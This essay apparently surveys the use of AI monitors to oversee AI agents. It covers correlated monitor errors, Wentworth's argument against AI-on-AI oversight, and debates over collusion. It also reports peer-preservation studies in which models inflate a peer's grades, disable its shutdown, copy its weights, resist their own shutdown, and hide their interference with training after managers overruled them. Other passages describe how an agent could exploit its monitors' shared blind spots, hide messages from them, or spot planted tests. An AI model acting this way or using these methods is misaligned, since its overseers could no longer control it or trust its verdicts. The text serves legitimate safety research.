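In every row the second monitor catches 90% of all violations, so testing it alone would not reveal the difference between the rows. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives an example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both models err on 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, and on 5% if the worse model also errs whenever the better one does.

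Two monitors' misses can be correlated even if the monitors share no flaw, because some violations are harder to spot. Suppose each monitor misses 2% of the easy violations and 42% of the hard ones, and one violation in five is hard. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both miss about 3.6% of all violations, a correlation of 0.28.

### The argument of "Godzilla Strategies"

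The alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), argues against relying on one AI to oversee another. His title comes from a comic essay by James Mickens, who compared using software to correct hardware errors to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. Wentworth's argument, including a point he made in the comments, runs roughly as follows:

1. The plan uses one poorly understood system to restrain another.
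2. Something that the planners did not foresee will go wrong.
3. People cannot recover from such a failure, because they brought in the overseeing AI to notice problems that they could not notice themselves.
4. The plan therefore collapses at the first unforeseen failure, however many foreseen ones its designers have dealt with.

Wentworth adds that a mayor of Tokyo who could find no fault in such a plan should still not conclude that it was safe. This makes the argument hard to answer by fixing particular problems. One commenter objected that the argument would count against any plan, much as one could reject every aeroplane design because anything that flies can fall.

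The third premise is doubtful for today's systems. People discovered the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI changed its safeguards afterwards. The premise becomes more plausible as agents take on work that people cannot check, and it holds most clearly for harm that is irreversible or stays hidden.

Several commenters replied that engineers routinely build reliable machines from unreliable parts. One worked for a data storage company, whose products detect and repair faults using checksums (short numbers computed from the data, which reveal accidental changes) and error-correcting codes. These methods work so well that each new generation of storage can use hardware with higher error rates. Another pointed to watchdogs, small processors that restart a frozen computer, and to safety-critical systems that act only when three computers agree.

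The storage engineer also argued that an overseeing AI can do little damage if all it can do is switch the other AI off. If it fails to act, people are no worse off than without it, unless they have grown careless. Hundreds of safeguards that each work only some of the time might then give decent protection. For example, if 100 independent safeguards each catch 5% of dangerous behaviour, only about 0.6% gets past them all.

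Wentworth answered that error-correcting codes rest on the information theory of Claude Shannon and Richard Hamming, which shows how many errors a given code can detect and repair. AI oversight has no comparable theory. He also expected the failures of many AI safeguards to be highly correlated, because a change in how the watched model thinks could make a whole set of detectors fail at once, even without deception. He conceded that AI oversight might work alongside excellent tools for understanding models, but thought the tools would then provide nearly all the safety.

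Another commenter defended Wentworth's conclusion on different grounds, arguing that reliability engineering assumes faults are random and mostly independent. Even disk drives don't fully fit that assumption, since drives from the same batch tend to fail together.

The storage engineer's point about the off switch holds despite these answers, because a monitor that shares most of the watched model's errors still catches the rest. But nobody can justify multiplying small failure probabilities without evidence that the failures are independent.

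### Why deliberate misbehaviour is not a random fault

A 32-bit checksum fails to detect random damage to a file about once in four billion cases. But someone who alters the file on purpose can compute a new checksum to match. Engineers protect against this with digital signatures, which nobody can forge without a secret key.

A random fault occurs regardless of where the checks are weak, but a model trying to evade them can look for the weak places. Suppose there are 1,000 ways for the firm's agent to leak data, and two monitors each miss 100 of them, including ten that both miss. An agent that leaks data by accident, in a random way, gets past both monitors 1% of the time. An agent that knows the ten ways can use one of them and succeed every time. Because *a* and *b* are averages over a set of cases, they don't show how often the same monitors will miss an agent that chooses its case.

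To choose well, the agent needs information about the monitors. It might get this by observing which of its attempts fail. If the monitor is a similar model, the agent's own sense of what looks suspicious may also be a good guide to what the monitor will flag. Similarity between the two models would thus help a deliberate evader as well as making honest errors coincide. (Two models might also cooperate deliberately, which is a separate problem.)

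Training can have the same effect even if the model doesn't intend it. If a developer penalises whatever a monitor flags, training favours misbehaviour that the monitor misses. In Google's accidental training run, the penalty similarly made unmentioned shortcuts more common.

### How similar real models' errors are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

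This 60% measures how often two models' wrong answers match, not how often both models are wrong, so it is not the *r* in the formula. Question writers also make some wrong options more tempting than others, so models could choose the same ones without having much in common.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for another source of misleading agreement. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, even if their errors are independent. The researchers therefore measured how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

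similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The measure also counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounted for the probability each model gave each option. Among 130 models, the more capable ones were more similar by this measure, even though the comparison covered only models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

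In a second experiment, nine models marked the answers of 39 others as right or wrong without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). When Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on which model did the marking. They note that they have not shown that similarity causes the higher marks.

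Larger panels do not remove the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth. For *k* models with an average correlation *r* between their errors, the formula is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

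Nine models with an average correlation (*r*) of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation cannot raise that number above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On this set, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two other sets, the best single model beat the majority vote.

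Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, but people disagree on many of the items. Some shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings. That explanation applies less well to questions of law, where *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one to trust.

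*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at about 0.1 to 0.3. Part of the correlation comes from forecasting itself, since an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But that applies to people too, so it cannot easily explain why the models' errors are so much more correlated.

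Gorbett and colleagues tested something closer to monitoring. They had pairs of models, drawn from 15 models in five families, judge whether claims were true, and measured how often both accepted a false claim. Based on the models' answers, the rate was 13.3%. It would have been 9.3% if the models' errors were independent, so correlation added 4.0 points.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained probes to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. This lowered the rate of shared errors to 9.1%, almost entirely because the probes were more accurate than the models' written answers. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers, so the probes did not provide more independent evidence.

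These tests used simple claims rather than an agent's commands. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output. The exact figures should not be applied to monitors, but all the studies are evidence against assuming by default that two models' errors are independent.

### When a model judges its own actions

A developer can also ask the watched model to check its own actions. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how well ten models do this. In one arrangement, a model rated a piece of code or another action in a new conversation, where it appeared as material from the user. In the others, the model rated the action in the original conversation, either in the same reply as the action or in the next one. The action was the same each time, so any difference in the rating came from how the researchers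 presented it.

In one coding test, a model working in a new conversation rated a randomly chosen correct change to a program above a randomly chosen faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its own code in the next reply and to 89% when it rated the code in the same reply. In another test, models were up to five times as likely to approve unsafe code that they had written after reading planted instructions.

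The bias was largest when a model judged its own bad actions. Ratings of faulty code rose more than ratings of correct code, so the check became less reliable at catching faults, which is its main purpose. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. Letting one of the models reason at greater length did not consistently help.

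Just telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias appeared when the conversation showed the action as the model's own, and it was usually much weaker for actions another model had taken. A developer who tests a self-checking model on a fixed set of other models' actions may therefore miss the problem. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is uncertain.

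The remedy is to review the action in a new conversation, as Claude Code's monitor and OpenAI's Auto-review in effect do by making a separate call to a model. This takes some extra computing because the model has to process the material again. A new conversation removes the model's bias towards its own actions, but a copy of the same model still has the same gaps in its knowledge.

### Training methods that fail together

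A monitor and the model it watches are often trained in similar ways, so a weakness in the training method can affect both. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked seven AI safety methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. The table shows their assessment of five of the methods. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers alter a model's internal activity to change its behaviour.

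| Could this condition defeat the method? | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost | No | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model learns early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
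| Narrow training on bad behaviour spreads widely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checking work is no easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first three methods are the easiest to add to current training, but they share almost all their weaknesses, so combining them gives much less protection than three independent safeguards would. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Only the last condition clearly makes both fail, though nobody has shown that debate works in practice on the most capable models.

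Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures were independent, but once in ten cases if they were perfectly correlated. The table records Dung and Mai's judgements rather than measured failures, and they call the analysis exploratory. They also left monitoring out of it. But if training on feedback leaves a watched model with a tendency to fake good behaviour, a monitor trained in the same way could have that tendency too.

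### What makes errors more independent, and what it costs

Using a monitor from a different developer may do little to prevent shared failures. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, partly because the mixed pairs included some less accurate models.

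The formula shows how much less accurate the new monitor can be before such a change stops helping. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of violations and their misses have a correlation of 0.36. If the director replaces one with a monitor from another family and the correlation falls to 0.26, the pair catches more violations only if the new monitor misses less than about 15%. Replacing a monitor with a much weaker one from a different developer will therefore usually make the pair worse.

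The same reasoning applies to the finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Greater accuracy can outweigh greater similarity, at least for unintentional errors. If two monitors each miss 20% of violations and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, both miss the same 7.2% of violations. If each misses 10% and the correlation is 0.5, both miss the same 5.5%.

Training models on different data might make them differ more, but it can also make a monitor too narrow, like the one Yang and colleagues trained on insecure code. Such a monitor could supplement a general one but not replace it. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and that a different network design might not be enough to reverse the trend.

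Giving monitors separate evidence is more promising. Zanolini (2026) found in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that wrong approvals persisted among monitors that had read the same record, so separate sources mattered more than the number of votes. For the customer table, one monitor could read the command while another checked the database's record of when people last used the table. The misleading name could not affect that record. Probes and written answers, by contrast, are two ways of reading one model's response to the same text.

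The drawback is that each monitor may have less evidence, as Claude Code's monitor does. A director can limit this problem by giving the missing evidence to a second monitor and letting either monitor block a command. But if each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless commands, and their errors are independent, the pair will block nearly 2% of harmless commands.

Directors can also measure shared errors instead of guessing from the developers' names. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets. That range is far larger than the difference between families. The most direct test is to give both monitors known violations and count how many they both miss.

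Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The director asks both monitors about a claim and its opposite, such as "this command sends data outside the firm" and "this command keeps all data inside the firm". If both monitors accept both claims, they must share an error. The test gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because two monitors that accept the false claim and reject the true one show the same pattern, one acceptance and one rejection, as two monitors that are right.

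## Whether the monitor would act against another model

A monitor might recognise a violation and approve it anyway, because it has an aim of its own or is lenient towards other models. Two models can also miss the same violation without either having a motive to overlook it. Comparing monitors' errors on test cases may not reveal deliberate approval, since a monitor could judge honestly in tests but not in real use.

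### The regress argument

A common objection to AI monitoring is that it only moves the problem from one model to another:

1. A director who does not know that a model's motives are good needs to watch that model.
2. Nobody knows that the watched model's motives are good, because training may have given it motives that its behaviour does not reveal.
3. Developers make monitors by similar methods, so nobody knows that the monitor's motives are good either.
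4. The director therefore needs to watch the monitor too.

A second monitor made in the same way would need a third, and so on without end.

The first premise leaves out what a model can do. The firm's coding agent can delete files and send data to other servers, but its monitor can only return verdicts. Even a monitor with bad motives can therefore do serious harm only by letting through a violation the agent attempts.

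The second premise is hard to deny. Holden Karnofsky, in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, compares the problem to professional cycling, where Lance Armstrong seemed unusually clean because he hid his drug use so well. A long record of good behaviour is some evidence of good motives, but a model that hid bad motives well could have the same record.

The third premise is true of the monitors in Claude Code and Codex, which both ran on general-purpose models at launch. But similar methods don't necessarily produce the same motives. As with errors, the chance that both models have a bad motive depends on how strongly their motives are correlated, and is highest if the monitor is a copy of the watched model. The premise is a reason to doubt the monitor, but it doesn't show that adding one is useless.

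The conclusion is also less troubling than it sounds, because a person can check the monitor without adding another one. The person plants known violations among the real commands and counts how many the monitor flags. If the monitor lets through one violation in ten at random, it has a 0.5% chance of flagging all of 50 planted ones (0.9 to the fiftieth power). The regress then ends with a person, who has a modest amount of work to do. The check fails if the monitor can tell planted violations from real ones, which is a serious concern now that models often identify situations as possible tests.

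### Able enough to judge, simple enough to trust

The most promising way out of the regress is to use a weaker model as the monitor. People may have studied it for longer, and it may be too limited to carry out a long deception. But it may also be too limited to understand what the watched model is doing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ask whether AI monitors would be clever enough to understand every trick for evading detection, and whether they would be simple enough that people need not fear betrayal. They raise these questions in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

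A monitor must be capable enough to recognise the watched model's misbehaviour, but not so capable that the director no longer has good grounds to trust it. If every model that meets the first condition fails the second, no suitable monitor exists.

Both limits can change. *R* is low when checking is easier than doing. The firm's monitor can notice that a command sends an access key to an unknown server without knowing how to speed up a sales report. It would need far more ability to notice that the agent had quietly biased a piece of research. Written reasoning lowers *R*, as OpenAI found when weak models monitored stronger agents, so *R* will rise if models do more of their thinking without text.

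Directors can raise *T* by studying the monitor more closely or by restricting it. Karnofsky suggests several kinds of limited AI, such as systems that pursue aims only over the next few hours, or that lack knowledge of human psychology and so cannot manipulate people. A monitor with no goals of its own would be another kind. Karnofsky expects AIs without such limits to be more powerful eventually, so a director may have to use a weaker model to monitor a stronger one.

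### The argument that capable AIs would collude

An untrustworthy monitor is more dangerous if it cooperates with the watched model. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs will probably collude once they are capable enough to matter. They compare people overseeing such AIs to children governing a city of sociopaths. While the sociopaths fight one another, the children can reward anyone who informs on a plot, but this works only until the sociopaths can seize the treasure that pays for the rewards.

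A simple calculation shows what this argument depends on. Let *q* be the chance that a joint takeover succeeds, *S* one AI's share if it does, *L* that AI's loss if it fails and *w* the reward for informing. A purely self-interested AI does better by joining when

*qS* − (1 − *q*)*L* > *w*

With invented values of 100 for *S*, 10 for *L* and 5 for *w*, joining is the better option when *q* is above about 14%. People can raise the reward, but they cannot offer more than they own, and a successful takeover would give the AIs all of it.

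Yudkowsky and Soares add that the temptation would be greatest if people were using AIs to build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that shared human values. Completing it would end the other AIs' chances of getting what they want. They also point out that models trained separately can already send each other secret messages.

Yudkowsky and Soares's second argument is that every extra AI adds new ways to fail. A monitor may not understand the model it watches, or may turn against people. Even if it catches an AI cheating, people may not know how to fix that AI. They suspect that complicated arrangements mainly make the weak point harder to find, and that adding AIs is unlikely to help people who can't get good work out of one.

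*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes how AIs with different aims could reach an agreement. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most intellectual work.) If they reasoned in similar ways, each could predict what the others would do without communicating. They might also inspect one another's code to check that a promise was sincere, or hide messages in ordinary text. The essay describes these methods as plausible but unnecessary, because powerful groups that hate each other have often joined forces against weaker ones just by communicating more easily among themselves.

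### Checks and balances between AIs

Others hope instead that AIs with different aims would restrain one another. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) discusses one version of this hope, the prediction in the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* that a variety of AIs would reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. The paper contrasts this with Yudkowsky's worry that the AIs might respect one another's interests while acting towards humans as a single unchecked government.

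Weaker parties can also gain when stronger ones compete for their support, as a small country may win concessions from two rival powers. If an AI's aims conflict with people's, they probably conflict with other AIs' aims too, so it might gain by exposing those AIs. People also act first, because they choose which AIs to run and how each can be rewarded for informing on others.

The *Common-Sense Case* describes this hope and rejects it. Its counterexample is a tribe that offers its local knowledge to two rival colonial powers. The powers, which talk to each other far more often than to the tribe, discover what it is doing and make each other better offers. One commenter replied that AIs that partly share human values might ally with people, much as the Allies joined together against the Axis in the Second World War. But that assumes enough AIs partly share human values, which the regress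 argument puts in doubt.

The director of a present-day monitor is in a much better position than the tribe, because the director controls how the two models communicate. Claude Code's monitor sees the agent's commands but not its explanations, which leaves the models little room to bargain. They could still bargain to some extent, because the agent could hide a message in the wording of a command, and the monitor's reason for a refusal is sent back to the agent.

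Karnofsky argues that developers can give auditing AIs different incentives from the AIs they audit. An AI with an unintended aim that finds a security flaw might keep it secret until it becomes useful. The AI would have much more reason to reveal the flaw if its training rewarded only finding and fixing flaws. The incentive is even stronger if several such AIs are rewarded only for flaws the others missed, because none can count on the rest to stay silent.

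Secrecy is also harder in a larger group. If each of 20 monitors independently has a 5% chance of exposing a plot, the plot stays secret only 36% of the time. Copies of one model might all decide the same way, so Karnofsky proposes a mixture of AIs, including some weaker ones. Rewards in training still cannot guarantee a motive, and Karnofsky accepts that auditors might decide silence serves their own aims better. People may also be unable to settle a dispute between two AIs, just as an eight-year-old would struggle to judge whether one adult was right that another was lying. Karnofsky warns that, at some level of ability, AIs might coordinate so well that using one to supervise another becomes hopeless.

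The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends the wider practice of using AI labour to make AI safer. AI is likely to accelerate the development of more capable AI, so safety work that depends on human labour alone would fall behind. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AIs can greatly improve safety but cannot yet overpower humanity. This sweet spot may not exist, or developers may pass through it too quickly to benefit.

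Carlsmith also raises the worry that AIs capable enough to help meaningfully might be capable of taking over, so developers would need to make them largely trustworthy first. Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, call this an "ordering error". Carlsmith takes seriously both this worry and the danger that AIs would sabotage safety work in particular, but thinks it would be foolish to give up such a powerful tool before making a real effort to use it.

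The ordering problem is less severe for a monitor than for an AI that does safety research. The research AI needs to write code, run experiments and perhaps shape the next generation of models, while a monitor needs only to read evidence and return a verdict. A director can therefore restrict the monitor much more tightly and still get useful work from it.

### Models that protect other models

The collusion argument mostly concerns AIs more capable than today's monitors. But researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz have already tested whether current models will judge another model honestly when an honest judgement would get that model shut down (Potter and colleagues, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, 2026).

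The researchers put each model to work as an agent at a fictional company, OpenBrain. The agent learned about a second agent, its "peer", with which it had supposedly worked before. Nobody told it to protect the peer. There were six scenarios of four kinds:

| The model's task | Result of doing it faithfully | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the peer's finances or answers | The peer fails and the company shuts it down | Inflating the grade |
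| Grade the peer, with access to the shutdown settings | The same | Disabling the shutdown |
| Grade the peer and shut it down if it fails, with or without human oversight | The same | Carrying out the shutdown less often when unobserved |
| Clear or move files from a server due to close | The company loses the peer's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Saving the weights elsewhere |

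The researchers tested eight models, and all protected their peers to some extent. Five came from American companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The other three, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7, came from Chinese companies. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) gives some of the highest rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro saved a peer's weights in up to 97%. These are peaks for particular models and tasks, so they are weak evidence of how an average model behaves.

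The peer's presence also affected how the models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials on average when it knew of a peer, and in 1% otherwise. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to resist the peer's shutdown openly, refusing tasks that would cause it and calling them unethical.

The researchers varied the agent's relationship with its peer by giving the agent a record of earlier trust games. A good peer had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a neutral one 5.2 and a bad one 2.1. The models protected even bad peers, but protected good ones more.

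*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same group, describes the comparison conditions. To measure grade inflation, the researchers subtracted the rate at which a model inflated grades when nobody had mentioned a shutdown, so that general leniency would not be counted as protecting another model.

Other parts of the design are more open to alternative explanations. In the version with human oversight, the company also threatened to retrain or replace evaluators that disobeyed, so a difference in behaviour could reflect the threat as well as the observation. In the deletion task, the instructions were to clear a server, and the basic version didn't forbid making a copy first. A cautious human administrator might well have saved a file of that size. The transfer task is stronger evidence, because its rules excluded older files and the peer's weights were too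 old.

### Replications and newer models

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* independently repeated the main experiments on five of the models, running each combination of model, scenario and relationship 50 times. The effect went in the same direction as in the original experiments in most scenarios. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had changed the model in the meantime. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to what a director would see.

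The replication also swapped the AI peer for a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept everything else the same. Across four models, protection did not differ significantly between the AI and the human, so loyalty to AI in particular is unlikely to be the main cause.

Smaller models in the Qwen3.5 family generally protected peers more than larger ones did, though the trend was uneven. This complicates the case for weak monitors, because a small model may be more inclined to give a lenient verdict even if it is less able to plan a deception.

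More reasoning had no consistent effect. It increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash, reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and produced no clear pattern in the newer Kimi K3. In a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, the total of the four measured rates hardly changed over three stages of training (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points). But the model saved weights less often and behaved differently more often when it thought nobody was watching, so measuring only the first behaviour would have shown a large improvement.

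In a separate experiment, reported in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Rundong Yang tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. Mentioning a peer raised GPT-4o's resistance to its own shutdown from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. But the four models fell into three groups: some overrode the instruction strategically, some refused on principle and some complied fully. Evidently, not every model protects its peers in every set-up.

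*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test of later models. An agent at a fictional AI project had to run training that would remove a model's capacity for a kind of introspection. The agent had already objected, and its managers had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference in one run. The ten other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, never concealed interference in 200 runs, but each interfered openly in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs.

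Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for scenarios that produced failures, so these rates do not predict ordinary behaviour. But whether interference is open or hidden matters for monitoring. If a monitor openly refuses to judge another model, the director knows that the check has not taken place and can use something else, whereas a false verdict gives the director no warning.

### What might explain the behaviour

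Potter and colleagues describe the models as pursuing a goal that nobody assigned. The evidence is that the models reached the same outcome by several routes and that some, in reasoning they believed nobody would read, wrote about how to help the peer. In the replication, 99% of Kimi K2.5's protective runs contained reasoning that acknowledged and justified the conflict with its instructions. That makes it unlikely that Kimi, at least, simply misunderstood them.

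A goal in this sense need not involve any feeling for the peer. Yujin Potter said the term "peer-preservation" describes an outcome without claiming an intrinsic motive, according to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026). John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios the behaviour was unsurprising in models trained on human data, because people tend to protect one another.

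Another explanation is that developers have trained models to avoid causing harm, and the models apply this too widely. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that the researchers suggested a general aversion to harming other agents as an explanation. Haiku's open refusals and the similar treatment of human employees fit this well. But harm avoidance alone does not explain why models protected good peers more than bad ones, since shutdown is equally final for both. A mixture of harm avoidance and the human habit of repaying cooperation would account for both findings.

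Role-play is harder to rule out. A fictional company, a loyal partner and an imminent shutdown resemble the start of a story about rebellious machines, and a model may continue the story in the way the user seems to expect. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* warns that extreme scenarios can produce misbehaviour in this way. Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the possibility that it was being tested in 12 of its 20 runs. It concealed its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether role-play explains the behaviour.

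In a follow-up, Potter's group also ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI, a tool that companies use to build agents. Kahn reports that the model frequently saved its peer's weights there too. This makes it less likely that the custom test software caused the behaviour, though the company and the shared history were still fictional.

The sharpest dispute is over the wording of the prompt. Kahn describes research that Google DeepMind published in March 2026 on models that scheme to prevent their own shutdown. The researchers traced most of this behaviour to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the assigned goal. Without such language, which companies rarely use, the behaviour almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language.

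Song's reply answers the specific criticism but leaves a related one unanswered. The standard prompt in her group's experiments told the agent that it could not ask for clarification, needed no permission and should keep working until nothing remained to do. An employee unsure about deleting a colleague's work would normally ask somebody, which this prompt ruled out. In its follow-up, the group calls this text "agency-eliciting" and includes a version without it, as well as versions that state the rules explicitly or replace the peer's weights with a customer database. If a plain instruction removed the behaviour, directors could manage it easily. If the agent kept protecting the weights but did not protect the database, that would be much stronger evidence of concern for the peer.

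Results on other kinds of resistance are mixed. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting its own shutdown once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. In tests described by Jannes Elstner, scheming was close to zero without special prompting, and wording from real products rarely induced it. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found no unprompted scheming by Gemini models in a real internal setting. But *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, based on more than 100,000 trials, found that some models resisted shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction to allow it.

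How often models protect their peers therefore probably depends a good deal on prompt wording. That is only partly reassuring, because directors write prompts too and could accidentally make a monitor just as lenient.

### Willingness to report and collusion

The peer-preservation experiments show that a model's verdict can depend on what will happen to the model it judges. This is a serious problem for an AI that manages other agents and decides which ones to retire. It may be a much smaller problem for a monitor like the one in Claude Code, which judges individual commands and has no record of friendship with the agent. If the monitor blocks a command, the agent usually has to retry once. These conditions are closer to the experiments' baseline, in which nobody mentioned a shutdown, than to the scenarios with the highest rates of peer preservation.

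Directors can keep it that way by withholding information that the monitor does not need. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes removing model names from the material that supervising models receive. Removing names alone may have little effect, since models also protected human colleagues. Withholding the shared history and the consequences of the verdict should do more. Withholding the history would also prevent a watched model from exploiting the monitor's leniency by planting a false record of past cooperation.

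A director can measure a monitor's remaining leniency by showing it the same violations twice, once with a statement that flagging a violation will shut the agent down and once without. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 25% when the statement is present, the extra 15 points are due to the stated consequence rather than difficulty recognising the violations.

None of this is evidence of collusion, in which each model acts expecting the other to cooperate. In the peer-preservation scenarios, the protection was one-sided. The peer did not ask for help, offer anything in return or take any part in the task. The break-in at Hugging Face was closer to collusion. According to *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, OpenAI's agents set up a message board without authorisation and took forbidden actions to help one another. But those agents were all trying to complete tasks, so helping one another could serve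 their own work, whereas a monitor that joined in would be acting against the job it had been given.

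## What it means for a model to have no goals of its own

A monitor with no goals of its own would have no reason to protect another model or collude with it. Whether developers can build one depends partly on what "goal" means, because in some senses of the word even a thermostat has a goal.

### Four meanings of "goal"

When people say a model has a goal, they may mean that developers trained it on an objective. Training a language model to predict text lowers its average penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The finished model need not be trying to lower anything. The objective explains why the model behaves as it does, much as evolution explains why people like sugar, although hardly anyone eats sugar to have more descendants.

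People may also mean that the system is following an instruction. The firm's monitor checks commands against five rules because it is instructed to, and would check them against other rules if the firm rewrote the policy.

In a looser sense, a system has a goal if describing it as wanting something helps to predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, in which an observer assumes that the system has beliefs and desires and predicts that it will act sensibly on them. Someone playing against a chess program does better by assuming that it wants to win than by studying its code. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a formal version of this idea, in which a decision is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that it is well predicted by the hypothesis that it maximises that outcome. A mouse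 that wanders through a maze at random scores lowest for the goal of reaching the cheese, and one that always takes the single best route scores highest.

In the strictest sense, a system has a goal if it steers towards an outcome and keeps doing so when circumstances change, for example by finding another route when somebody blocks the first. Potter's group described peer-preservation as a goal partly in this sense.

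For a monitor, the important question is whether it steers towards an outcome that the director did not assign. Following the policy is what the director wants, and describing the monitor as "wanting" to catch violations does no harm. A tool-like monitor can be defined by what its verdict depends on. Let *E* be the evidence about a command, and *C* what will happen to the agent, the monitor or anyone else because of the verdict. The monitor is tool-like if, for every *C*,

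P(verdict, given *E* and *C*) = P(verdict, given *E*)

The harm the command itself would do belongs to *E*, because the rules refer to it. Models in the peer-preservation tests violated this condition when they gave higher grades because a low grade would shut down a peer. A monitor that meets the condition can still be ignorant or biased, but it does not choose its verdicts for their effects.

### The argument over tools and agents

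The idea of a powerful AI that only answers questions is older than today's language models. Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) criticised the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for neglecting this idea. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into accepting the first.

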